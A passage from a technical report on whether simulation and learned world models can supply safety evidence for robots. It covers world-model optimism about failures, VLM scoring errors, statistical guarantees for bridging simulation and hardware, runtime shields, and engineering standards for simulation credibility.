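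The training data make this error likely. People usually record robots to teach them a task, so most recordings show the task succeeding. The data therefore include thousands of examples of a gripper closing near an object and lifting it, but few of a gripper closing and lifting nothing.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, measured how the error depends on the policy. They ran the VLA OpenVLA in the first version of WorldGym, a world model for testing robot policies. They compared the results with those from LIBERO, a physics simulator, rather than from a physical robot. The world model's training data included runs of OpenVLA, so they added random noise to OpenVLA's actions to produce behaviour unlike the training data.

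| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, "Spatial" tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Normal, "Object" tasks | 72% | 56% |
| Normal, "Goal" tasks | 56% | 28% |
| Normal, "Long" tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| More noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Most noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the normal policy's success rate and overestimated those of the noisy policies. Quevedo and colleagues point out that it ranked policies correctly within each group, but it did not do so across the two groups. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the normal policy succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. With slight noise, it succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the world model. The 50% figure has a standard error of 15 points, so the noisy policy's higher score may be due to chance.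 Even so, the world model did not reproduce the 58-point drop seen in LIBERO.

This is a bad pattern for a safety test because a robot often causes harm when it does something unusual, and the model was too optimistic about those actions. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives a similar warning about WorldGym and WorldEval, which feeds a coded description of the policy's behaviour into the video generator. Developers validate both by checking whether they rank policies correctly, but a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model.

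### Training on failures

ProWorld's developers tried to correct the optimism by adding failures to the training data. They replayed successful runs from a physics simulator with the arm slightly displaced, so that the gripper missed, and the simulator computed what happened to the object. These failed runs made up 10% of the data in the last round of training before the tests.

They then compared generated and real success rates for three policies on four tasks, using 200 trials on a physical robot. The failure data raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, which could easily be chance with 12 pairs of rates. The straight lines that they fitted to the results show a more useful change:

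| Real success rate | Generated rate without failure data | Generated rate with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 10% | 26% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

The improvement was largest for policies that usually fail, where imagined successes are most harmful. But a policy that never succeeds on the robot would still appear to succeed in about one in nine generated runs. These figures are approximate because each success rate on the real robot comes from only about 17 trials.

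The added failures also cover a narrow range of accidents. The developers kept a replay only if the object rose less than a threshold of at most 5 cm, so the set excludes a cup that slips out of the gripper 10 cm above the table. Only the target object could react to contact in these replays, so an arm that swung into a neighbouring glass would leave it standing. Such accidents may appear elsewhere in ProWorld's 6,486 hours of training data.

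Because the failures come from a physics simulator, ProWorld can also inherit the simulator's errors. If the simulator makes cups too stable, the world model will learn that a bumped cup stays upright.

Learned world models can also introduce visible errors during contact. In the Veo study, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another one. In RoboWorld, scenes were usually stable until the robot touched an object, which might then fall apart or change shape. Such errors can cause false alarms or hide a safety violation. For example, if a cup becomes too blurred to make out, nobody can tell whether it would have spilled.

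### Errors in automated scoring

Thousands of generated runs are useful only if a person or a model scores them. Vision-language models (VLMs) can do this with little human effort, but they add a second source of false successes. The world model may show the robot succeeding where the physical robot would fail, and the VLM may score a failed run as a success.

Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on real and simulated videos with known outcomes and found that it rarely mistook a failure for a success. Generated videos seem harder to judge. Jeon and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human ones on about 100 generated runs and found that GPT-4o's were about one point higher on a scale from 0 to 5. It rated some runs as successes or near-successes although the scene had hardly changed. If GPT-4o overrated every policy by the same amount, all the scores would be too high, but the policies'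 ranking would stay the same.

A common way to reduce a VLM's errors is to ask it several times. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains policies in generated video, takes the majority of five VLM judgements for each run. If a VLM mistakes a failure for a success 20% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority makes that mistake only 6% of the time. But if the generated video wrongly shows a cup rising after a missed grasp, all five judgements will probably be wrong.

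RoboWorld's scoring rules suit a ranking by skill but would be unsuitable for safety. GPT-4o receives one frame per second, so if the gripper brushes somebody's hand for 0.3 seconds, there is a 70% chance that no frame shows it. The system also splits each 30-second run in half, keeps the higher of the two scores and skips the second half if the first already shows success. An arm that delivers a cup in the first half and knocks it over in the second would keep its full score.

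The scale has a similar effect. A run gets 3 or 4 points if the target object falls apart at or after contact, because the world model is at fault and the policy had at least reached the object. This is fair to the policy, and replacing the scale with plain success or failure lowered the rank correlation with real results from 0.970 to 0.922. For a safety test, however, runs in which the object falls apart should count as unknown, since most spills, drops and collisions happen at or after contact.

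VLMs are also poor judges of physics. Ma and colleagues asked one to rate contact, friction and force transfer in generated videos. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with human scores for how well each world model reproduced real runs. They conclude that current VLMs can't judge physical realism reliably enough for this purpose. A VLM that they trained on human scores did much better at judging whole runs, matching the human score for 88% of more than 5,000 videos. An error in one video out of eight may be acceptable for ranking world models, but if only 1% of runs contained a violation, the errors would far outnumber the violations.

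### Good pictures and useful predictions

Two benchmarks compare the visual quality of world models' videos with how useful the models are. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and combined 16 measures of video quality into one score. The score correlated strongly with human ratings of the videos (0.825), but less strongly with the models' usefulness for generating training data (0.600) and for planning a robot's actions (0.360).

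Shang and colleagues tested both uses against RoboTwin, a physics simulator, rather than a real robot. A later version of the benchmark, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), adds a physical two-armed robot. The two lower correlations are also very uncertain because only six models were tested in each role. With six points, a correlation of 0.360 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.9. The gap between looks and usefulness is plausible, but these correlations alone are not enough to establish it.

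Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.66 for image quality, nearly twice the score of Ctrl-World, a model built for robots. But it scored only 0.12 for how accurately the robot's arm moved, compared with 0.48 for Ctrl-World. In this test, Veo 3.1 received a written instruction, while Ctrl-World received the robot's actions. The result therefore isn't evidence against the robot version of Veo 2 in DeepMind's study, which also receives the robot's planned motion.

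Shang and colleagues also used two world models to test five versions of the VLA π0.5. Success rates from Ctrl-World correlated strongly with RoboTwin's, while those from Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated less strongly. Both models consistently overestimated success, which the team attributes partly to overfitting to successful runs.

WMBench, the benchmark in the *GigaWorld-1* paper, uses recordings of real robots as its reference. It contains 2,989 of them, covering eight tasks. Ma and colleagues report more than 324,000 generated runs, but these are short segments. It takes 20 to 30 of them to make a complete run, so there were between about 11,000 and 16,000 complete runs. People gave each one a score from 0 to 3:

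| | Looks realistic | Looks flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome as the real run | 3 | 2 |
| Different outcome | 1 | 0 |

Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with this score. The highest, at 0.88, was for how consistently objects keep their appearance. But the correlation is partly due to the score itself, which gives points for visual quality. A model that always predicts the right outcome but makes ugly videos would average 2 points, the same as a model that makes beautiful videos but predicts the outcome no better than chance, getting it right half the time. The first model is far more useful for a safety test.

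Two measures of visual stability had negative correlations, of −0.45 for the background and −0.42 for surface textures. Ma and colleagues explain that a frozen video is perfectly stable but does not reflect the robot's actions. A frozen video would also show no safety violations.

### High correlations and what they leave out

Some recent world models agree closely with results from real robots. Jeon and colleagues compared RoboWorld with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on physical trials in many places. They started 4,186 generated runs from the first images of real RoboArena trials. Across eight policies, the correlation between RoboWorld and RoboArena scores was 0.989, with a 95% interval from about 0.94 to nearly 1.

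| World model | What the correlation compares | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Success of one policy in altered scenes | Real robot | 0.86 |
| ProWorld, by Wang and colleagues | Success in 12 pairs of policy and task | Real robot | 0.95 |
| RoboWorld, by Jeon and colleagues | Scores of eight policies | Real-robot leaderboard | 0.989 |

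This is strong evidence that a learned world model can rank policies by skill. Ranking them this way also takes little compute, since RoboWorld's runs took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or about 86 seconds each. But none of these correlations includes a violation rate, and the hardware trials by Peng and colleagues showed that a high correlation for success can't replace that measurement.

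The correlations also don't cover unusual places. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to look like a mine tunnel, an operating room, a spacecraft and five other settings where testing is difficult. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, which they take as a sign that the method could be used before robots enter such places. But the leaderboard comes from the unedited scenes, so the result shows only that the policies kept their usual order in the generated mine. If dust or darkness changed the order in a real mine, a high correlation with the leaderboard would mean the method had ranked the policies wrongly.

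Force and touch are missing because these models output only video and, in ProWorld's case, joint positions and gripper opening. At the same speed, an arm can hit a trapped hand about four times as hard as a free hand, and a viewer would have to guess the difference from the hand's position. The contact in the "red block" test was a clear but incomplete warning, because it showed that the gripper reached the hand but not how hard it pressed.

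At 86 seconds per run, an operator could generate 2,995 runs in about three days on one processor. If none contained a violation, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate inside the world model is below 0.1%. That limit wouldn't apply to the real arm, however many runs the operator generated, because the training recordings are unlikely to contain rare accidents.

People are rare in these comparisons too. In the Veo tests, the person was a hand added to a picture, and a prop took its place in the physical tests. Nobody compared generated people's reactions to an approaching arm with real people's, so the tests can't show whether the mobile arm would stop in time for somebody who steps backwards without looking.

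Researchers could begin to measure violation rates without new physical trials. RoboArena has recordings of real trials, and RoboWorld has generated runs of the same policies from the same starting images. If people marked every dropped, toppled or wrongly handled object in both sets, without knowing each policy's score, they could calculate the correlation and the gap between the two sets for each kind of violation. This would leave out force and any hazard that never occurred in the recordings.

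## Can a safety guarantee proved in simulation hold on hardware?

A guarantee proved in simulation holds on hardware only if the simulated model allows for the real robot's errors. Engineers therefore have to measure how far the robot departs from the model, then prove safety for a model that includes departures of that size.

### Adding measured errors to the model

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for two robots that have to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Their method has five steps:

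1. Choose a simple model of the robot. Theirs tracks only position and heading, and takes a forward speed and a turning rate as commands.
2. Put the real robot in a random state, give it a random command, and measure how far its state one time step later is from the model's prediction. Repeat this N times.
3. Take the largest of the N errors as the gap between model and robot.
4. Enlarge the model by adding a random disturbance, no bigger than this gap, at every step.
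5. Run the controller in the enlarged model in many random scenarios, and accept it only if all of them end safely.

The number of samples determines what share of further samples the gap can be expected to cover, and the calculation is the same as for trials without a violation. After 299 samples, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of further samples will have errors no larger than the largest they saw.

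One of the two robots was a small wheeled machine in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. The team took 600 samples of the one-step error, a figure that combines position and heading, and the largest was 0.198. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of one-step errors are no larger than this. As a check, the team collected 2,400 samples in all, and more than 99.5% of them were below 0.198. The other robot was a four-legged walker, for which the largest error in 100 samples bounds 97% of errors.

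The team then tested controllers in the enlarged models. If a controller passes 300 random scenarios, it is safe in at least 99% of all such scenarios, again with 95% confidence. The team tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, which made it more likely that a poor controller would pass by luck. But they also ran the final controllers in 20,000 simulated scenarios and found them safe in at least 99%.

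On hardware, the Robotarium robot completed 40 runs among fixed obstacles and three other moving robots, and the walker completed 10 runs among fixed obstacles, all without a collision. These runs alone can't rule out collision rates of up to 7% for the Robotarium robot and 26% for the walker, so most of the confidence in the robots' safety has to come from the enlarged model.

One weakness of that model is that its disturbances are random and independent from step to step, so they partly cancel out. Suppose the gap is 1 cm, and each step's disturbance pushes the robot left or right by a random amount up to that size. After 100 steps without any steering correction, the robot is typically about 6 cm off course. But if a worn wheel pulls the real robot 1 cm to the left at every step, it ends up 1 m off course, although no single error exceeded the gap. A controller that corrects its course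 will reduce both deviations, but a test with random disturbances doesn't show whether it can handle a persistent one. Akella and colleagues accordingly conclude only that a controller that does well in the enlarged model "should likely" do well on hardware.

Engineers can avoid this weakness by planning for every possible sequence of disturbances up to the limit. This approach, called robust control, makes the robot more cautious.

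### From one step to a whole run

A safety property must hold for the whole run, but the gap between simulation and hardware, as estimated from samples, covers only some of the individual steps. A robot can pass a one-step check at more than 90% of moments in a run and still collide, as happened in the Jackal trials.

The simplest way to get from steps to runs is the union bound, which adds up the probabilities. If each step has a probability ε of an error larger than the gap, then for a run of T steps

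P(at least one uncovered error) ≤ T·ε

With 100 steps and ε = 1%, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To bring it down to 1%, ε has to be 0.01%, and that takes about 30,000 samples:

| Uncovered errors per step | Samples needed (95% confidence) | Limit for a run of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1% |

If driving the robot to a new random position takes 10 seconds, 30,000 samples take about three and a half days.

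The union bound is often pessimistic. If errors at different steps were independent, a run of 100 steps with ε = 1% would have a 37% chance of containing no uncovered error. But errors may cluster, for example when a robot crosses a wet patch of floor. The union bound is valid whether or not the errors are independent.

The union bound on the chance of an error larger than the measured gap reaches 100% after 200 steps (6.6 seconds) for the Robotarium robot, at 0.5% per step, and after 34 steps (3.4 seconds) for the walker, at 3% per step. The simulated tests allowed runs of up to 200 steps, so the measured gaps provide no guarantee for a full-length run on either machine. An error larger than the gap does no harm if the robot is far from any obstacle or the excess is small, which may be why the hardware runs went well.

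*Robustness without Wrinkles* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines the union bound with robust control for robot arms that handle rope and cloth. The method divides the permitted probability of error by the number of steps. If there are too few samples to support the result, it sets the error limit to infinity, so that no plan counts as safe. But on the physical arms, the team took only 100 samples and used a rounded limit of 3 cm, which covered 87% of them. With 13% of errors uncovered at each step, the union bound guarantees nothing for runs of eight steps or more. The arms did lift a rope over an obstacle and fold a cloth, which is evidence that the controller works but doesn't test the guarantee, because the limit was too small for the guarantee to apply.

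### Measuring the error over a whole run

Engineers can measure whole runs instead of adding up the error probabilities of individual steps. Suppose a robot completes 99 runs, and engineers record the largest distance between the predicted and real paths in each. If the next run comes from the same mix of tasks and conditions, its deviation is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 1% chance of being the largest, so the largest deviation in the first 99 runs covers the next run with 99% probability. This method, called conformal prediction, works for any error distribution. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls the union bound the naive option and uses a whole-run measure of this kind to get tighter limits.

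The 99% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the measurement of the 99 runs. Any one set of 99 runs may by chance be unusually smooth, and the limit could then cover fewer than 99% of future runs. To be 95% confident that the limit covers at least 99% of future runs, engineers need 299 runs. At 100 steps each, that is 29,900 steps, about as many as the union bound requires. But measuring whole runs also captures how errors build up, without a separate calculation.

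*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) uses the measured deviation as a safety margin. The method enlarges every obstacle by the margin, shrinks the goal area by the same amount, and runs an ordinary planner on the altered map. If the robot stays within the margin of its planned path, any path that is safe in the altered map is also safe in the real one.

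The planner was tested only in simulation, with one model standing in for reality and a less accurate one used for planning. With the safety margin set to cover 90% of cases for a simulated drone, every plan it returned reached the goal safely. On the same problems, a planner that ignored the model's errors succeeded about 55% of the time. However, a larger margin leaves less free space, so the planner more often finds no path.

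Natraj and colleagues stress that the guarantee is an average over similar planning problems and doesn't apply to each one. Suppose 80% of a robot's tasks are in open rooms, where it always succeeds, and 20% are in narrow corridors, where it succeeds half the time. Its overall success rate is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee even though the robot fails half of its corridor tasks.

Choosing among plans can also weaken the guarantee. A planner may compare hundreds of candidate paths and pick the one that looks best, which may be the one the model overrates most. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which plans paths for vehicles with trailers, calibrates on the largest error in each trajectory. The paper warns that its guarantee doesn't cover all candidate paths at once, and that applying it to the chosen path also requires assuming that this path resembles the calibration runs.

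### When the robot's work differs from the samples

All of these methods assume that the robot will encounter the same mix of states and commands in use as it did during the measurements. If the mix differs, taking more samples of the same kind can't correct for it.

Suppose engineers give the mobile arm random commands in an empty kitchen, and 1% of the sampled steps are hard stops with a full load. If these are the only steps with errors above the limit, the limit holds for 99% of the sample. In a busy kitchen, where people keep stepping into the arm's path, hard stops with a full load might make up 10% of steps. The limit would then fail ten times as often as calculated, and each failure would occur while the arm was stopping to avoid a person.

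Akella and colleagues sampled positions and commands uniformly at random. A controller doesn't choose commands this way. It may, for example, turn sharply only near obstacles. The researchers expect each combination of robot and model to need its own sampling procedure, and they expect much of the future work to be on these procedures.

Engineers could sample from runs of the actual controller instead, with dummies in place of people. But if they then change the controller, it will visit different states, so they'll need new samples. They'll also need new ones when the brakes wear or the floor changes.

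### Gaps that depend on the state and the action

A single bound on the gap between simulation and hardware has to cover the largest mismatch, so it is too cautious the rest of the time. The mobile arm might match its model to within 2 mm when it moves slowly but only to within 3 cm in a fast turn. With a single bound of 3 cm, it would have to keep the larger margin even when moving slowly past a cup.

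*Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) introduced simulation-gap functions, which limit how far a simple mathematical model can differ from a detailed simulator, with a separate limit for each state and action. The paper treated the simulator as deterministic, meaning that the same action from the same state always has the same result. But many simulators add random noise to sensors and motors. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) reports 1,000 runs of a controller based on the earlier method in a noisy simulator, all from the same starting point. The simulated TurtleBot hit an obstacle in 44 of them.

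Their new method works as follows. The software covers the range of possible states with a fine grid. At each grid point, it applies every available action once in the simple model and 1,000 times in the simulator, and compares the model's prediction with the simulator's average result. It then fits a function that is at least as large as the difference at every grid point. The final limit is

gap(x, u) = fitted function(x, u) + L·r + δ

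Here x is the state and u is the action. The term L·r allows for states between grid points, where r is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point and L is the maximum rate at which the quantities involved can change with the state. The term δ allows for the error in estimating the average from 1,000 runs. The controller then has to tolerate any disturbance up to this gap.

With the new controller, none of 1,000 simulated runs ended in a collision. The improvement seems to come from allowing for the noise. Letting the limits vary with state and action probably helped little, because the fitted limits for the TurtleBot varied by less than 2% over their whole range.

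The paper's 95.95% guarantee for the TurtleBot applies only to the average path, which can pass between two obstacles even when individual runs hit one or the other. The derivation also bounds the error for one state and action at a time. A run goes through many of them, and extending the bound from one to all needs its own justification, as it did for Akella and colleagues' samples.

The guarantee relates a simple model to a simulator, and neither the TurtleBot test nor the pendulum test used a physical machine. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) likewise says its controllers should work in the real world if the simulator closely resembles reality.

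To extend the guarantee to hardware, engineers would have to add the gap between the simulator and the robot to the gap between the simple model and the simulator. If the simple model is within 2 cm of the simulator at each step, and the simulator is within 3 cm of the robot, the controller has to tolerate an error of up to 5 cm. If nobody has measured the gap between the simulator and the robot, the 2 cm bound guarantees nothing about the robot. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure that gap directly with real data, as Akella and colleagues did.

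### Training a policy to avoid situations where simulators disagree

The methods so far need a model simple enough to use in a planner or a proof. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a safety guarantee for policies trained by trial and error in many randomised simulators.

In this kind of training, each time step has a safety cost, such as 1 if a joint comes too close to its limit and 0 otherwise. The policy tries to do its task while keeping the expected total cost within a budget. Ordinary domain randomisation applies the budget to the average cost over all the simulators, but the real cost can still exceed it. The researchers construct an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, but a policy that stays within the budget in all of them exceeds it in reality.

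SPiDR adds a penalty for uncertainty. At each step, the software applies the policy's action in several simulators with different settings, such as friction or motor strength, and calculates the variance v of the states they predict. The policy then trains with the cost

penalised cost = cost + λ·v

where λ is a weight that the developers choose. If the simulators' predictions for the mobile arm's position differ by about 1 mm in a slow turn and about 1 cm in a fast one, the penalty is 100 times as large for the fast turn, so the policy learns to avoid it. In the paper's simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within the budget.

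The guarantee starts from a limit on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average of [γ·L/(1 − γ)]·D

D measures how far the simulated next state is from the real one, and L measures how sharply the expected future cost can change with the state. The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, gives later costs less weight. If γ is 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a small mismatch at each step has a large effect, much as it would over a run of 100 steps.

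Under the theorem, a policy that keeps its penalised cost within budget in simulation also keeps its expected cost within budget on the real robot. This requires a penalty of at least γ·L/(1 − γ) times the mismatch between reality and the worst simulator. Calculating this mismatch requires real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead.

The guarantee holds on hardware only under three assumptions. The expected cost must change smoothly with the state, which is doubtful for contact, where a shift of a millimetre may decide whether a cup tips over. A policy that meets the penalised budget must exist. The real robot must also behave much like the mixture of simulators. If all the simulated drawers lack the soft-close damper of the real one, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be small, even though every prediction is wrong.

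The theorem also limits the expected cost, not the cost of each run. If a spill has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, with no discounting, the arm can spill something in one run out of 20 and still satisfy the guarantee.

The team tested policies on two physical robots:

| Robot | Trials per policy | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled race car | 5 | Hitting obstacles (more at higher speed), leaving the track area |
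| Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot | 10 | Any joint in the outer quarter of its range |

SPiDR kept the cost within the budget on both robots, while policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots. The Go1 followed its commands about as well with either method, and the car did its task better with SPiDR because it drove more slowly and overshot the goal less often. The team also tried a simpler remedy, training the car with a budget of zero and no penalty, but the car still exceeded the real budget.

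These results don't fully test the claim that a policy will be safe the first time it runs on hardware. As and colleagues tried several values of λ on the real robots, and they advise developers to start with a large λ and lower it until the real cost approaches the budget. The first run is safe only if the initial λ is large enough, which depends on the developers' judgement of how good their simulator is.

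### A shield that doesn't depend on the task policy

A policy often performs its task worse on hardware because its cameras, its interpretation of instructions or its position estimates are less reliable there. A runtime shield can still prevent collisions if it relies on none of these. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes FEARL, a system built on this principle.

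FEARL splits the policy in two. A large neural network, the controller, interprets images and instructions and summarises them in a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, the safety module, receives this list along with readings from a safety sensor and chooses the action. In the indoor tests, the sensor was a LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The safety module received 11 of these distances, spread over the half-circle in front of the robot, and could choose to turn left, turn right or go forward.

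The safety rules refer only to the LiDAR distances. For example, if the rays straight ahead measure 0.2 m or less, the robot must not go forward. The safety module is small enough, with only two layers of 32 units, that software can check it against the rules for whole ranges of inputs at once. The check covers every possible controller output, so it stays valid even if the controller treats a wall as a doorway.

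Before deployment, the software divides possible inputs into a certified region, where the safety module satisfies the rules, and an uncertified one. Because the check relies on random sampling, a small part of the certified region, at most 0.5% in these tests, may be wrongly certified. While the robot is running, certified inputs need no further checks. For other inputs, the shield checks the proposed action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

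Corsi and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and ran it without retraining on a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a room of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. The certified region made up 77.1% of the possible inputs, and the shield intervened in 7.8% of steps. A larger certified region doesn't necessarily mean fewer interventions, because a robot may spend most of its time in a small part of the input range. In simulation, for example, an outdoor robot had a larger certified region than an indoor one (82.7% compared with 78.9%) but needed six times as many corrections.

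| 18 runs each on the physical robot | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 11 (61.1%) | 11 (61.1%) |
| Collided | 0 | 5 (27.8%) |

If the shield had no effect, there would be only about a 2% chance of all five collisions happening in the runs without it. Still, 18 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%.

The researchers attribute many of the failures to reach the goal to errors in the robot's estimate of its position. In one case, the tracking system reported the wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it kept avoiding obstacles because the shield uses only the LiDAR. But a shield can reduce task success. In simulation with a VLA controller, the shield cut violations from 2.7% to zero and lowered the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%.

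### What the shield's proof leaves to the sensor

The proof covers which action the robot chooses for a given set of LiDAR readings, but not whether those readings match the room. Corsi and colleagues state that the guarantee requires properly calibrated sensors. If the LiDAR overstates every distance by 10 cm, the rule for 0.2 m takes effect only at 0.1 m, and the shield cannot detect the error.

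A calibrated LiDAR can also miss obstacles. If a ray returns no valid reading, the software assumes 3 m of free space. Glass and shiny surfaces may not return the laser light, so the robot could drive into a glass door without breaking any rule in the proof.

The rays can also miss thin objects. The 11 rays are 18 degrees apart, so at a distance of 0.2 m the gaps between them are about 6 cm, wide enough for a chair leg.

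The readings also lag by 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on average, because the software averages the last three to five scans, taken about ten times a second. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 m/s, an obstacle straight ahead is up to 5 cm closer than its reading, which leaves enough of the 0.2 m to stop. If the mobile arm used the same software and rule at 1 m/s, it could already be touching the obstacle when the reading fell to 0.2 m.

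None of these faults would appear in a simulator that gives the LiDAR perfect readings and fills the room with large, solid blocks.

### Which assumptions need physical tests

Each of these guarantees depends on a fact about the real machine that no proof or simulation can establish:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What only physical tests can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled one-step errors (Akella and colleagues) | Most one-step errors, and safety in a model with random errors of that size | Whether errors in use resemble the samples or keep pushing the same way |
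| Whole-run margins (Natraj and colleagues) | Most runs, averaged over similar tasks | Whether new tasks produce similar deviations |
| Simulation-gap functions (Sangeerth and colleagues) | The average path in a simulator | How far the simulator is from the robot |
| SPiDR (As and colleagues) | The expected safety cost on the robot | Whether the penalty is larger than the real mismatch |
| FEARL (Corsi and colleagues) | The action chosen for given sensor readings | Whether the readings are right and the robot can stop in time |

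Many of these tests take much less effort than measuring a rare violation rate directly, and they can be run without endangering anyone. The operator of the mobile arm could place a glass panel, a chair leg and a dark curtain at known distances and compare those distances with the LiDAR readings. Repeated emergency stops at full speed and full load would show whether the arm stops within the distance the proof assumes. Logs from ordinary working days would show how often the arm brakes hard, and so whether the engineers sampled enough hard stops.

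The guarantees fit some of the arm's requirements better than others. Clearance and stopping depend on distances and speeds that a robot can measure, so engineers can write exact rules for them. A limit on contact force would also require the robot to measure force, which none of the hardware tests here included. Leaving the bleach alone is harder still to guarantee, because a LiDAR can't distinguish bleach from lemonade. Corsi and colleagues leave rules that depend on recognising an object for future work.

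## What do standards and regulators require before simulation counts as safety evidence?

The mobile arm's engineers may be satisfied with their own measurements, but customers and regulators also need a way to judge the simulator behind the safety claims. Engineering standards treat a simulator as credible only for a stated use, so the same simulator may provide good evidence about stopping distance but none about spills.

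### Credible for a stated use

Under NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), developers first record a model's intended use. After testing the model, they record its permissible uses, which depend on its assumptions and on the conditions in which its results matched measurements. Anyone who later wants to use the model records the proposed use and compares it with the permissible ones.

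If the proposed use goes beyond these limits, the results must carry a warning explaining which limit the team exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. For example, if the arm's developers compared simulated and real stops at speeds up to 1 m/s and then simulate a stop from 1.5 m/s, they would have to warn that the speed is 0.5 m/s over the limit and that any error in the braking distance could be 2.25 times as large as at 1 m/s.

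NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the conditions in which a model agrees with measurements, and notes that each output may have a different domain. For example, a simulator might predict clearance correctly throughout a kitchen but predict contact force correctly only for one gripper at low speed.

The amount of evidence a model needs depends on the decision it supports. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a medical-device standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40 and still in its first edition. It requires credibility in proportion to how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) gives a worked example in which a model identifies the worst-case size of a knee implant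 part for a fatigue test.

A simulator can help with the mobile arm in the same way, by finding the positions where a collision would be hardest. For this, it only has to rank the positions correctly. To replace the force test as well, it would have to predict the forces accurately.

NASA's standard includes a five-point scale for a model's influence on a decision. Influence is highest when there are no data from the real system, a similar system or another model, and lowest when there are ample data from the real system. Physical tests therefore make the decision less dependent on the simulator.

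### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a simulator solves its equations correctly, while validation checks whether its results match the real world closely enough for the intended use. A simulator can pass either check and fail the other.

The false contacts that threw a can out of a basket in RoboTwin were a verification problem. A simulator that gives a wet cup the friction of a dry one has a validation problem, because it may solve its equations perfectly and still use the wrong friction.

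V&V 40 adds a third question, applicability, which SimuTech Group's *New ASME V&V 40 Standard for Medical Devices Released* describes as the relevance of the validation work to a specific use. For example, force measurements on an arm with an empty gripper may be accurate but provide little evidence about the same arm carrying a heavy pot.

NASA's standard grades validation on five levels. The last column applies them to the mobile arm:

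| Level | Evidence | Example for the mobile arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient | A convincing video |
| 1 | The model's design suits the question | The simulator includes delay and braking |
| 2 | Some important results match a similar system | Stopping distances match those of another arm |
| 3 | All important results match the real system in a representative environment | All five requirements agree in a test kitchen |
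| 4 | All results match the real system over its full range of operation, in its real environment | The same, in the office kitchen where the arm works |

From level 2 upwards, a team can also compare its model with a more detailed one that has itself reached that level.

A simulator could reach level 2 by predicting task success while getting violations wrong, as Peng and colleagues' simulator did. A level is therefore informative about safety only if the team states which results it covers. The standard also advises against combining the validation level with the levels for other factors, such as verification, so careful programming can't make up for missing measurements.

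For a comparison to count as favourable, the standard requires at least that the uncertainty intervals of the simulated and real results overlap. This test is easier to pass with less data. Ten physical runs without a violation are consistent with any violation rate up to 31%, so a simulator that predicts 25% would pass. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the whole interval for the difference to fall within it. The standard requires teams to record their acceptance criteria but lets them choose the numbers, with no minimum level.

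A revised handbook from NASA (2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models, a category that includes learned world models.

### Virtual tests of driverless vehicles

Driving regulators have gone further than most in writing rules for simulated evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driverless systems in fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation, but the approval authority must also conduct or witness physical tests relevant to where the vehicle will operate. In one test, a dummy pedestrian crosses the vehicle's lane at 5 km/h. In another, the vehicle in front brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and other test parameters.

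For the simulated part, the manufacturer has to document the whole virtual toolchain, meaning all the simulation tools that support the validation, in a "simulation handbook". It covers:

1. the toolchain's assumptions and limits, and why the accepted difference between simulation and reality is small enough for the purpose of the test
2. checks for programming mistakes and numerical errors
3. a sensitivity analysis, which shows which inputs affect the results most
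4. comparisons with real measurements, such as detection rates, speeds and the moment when braking begins
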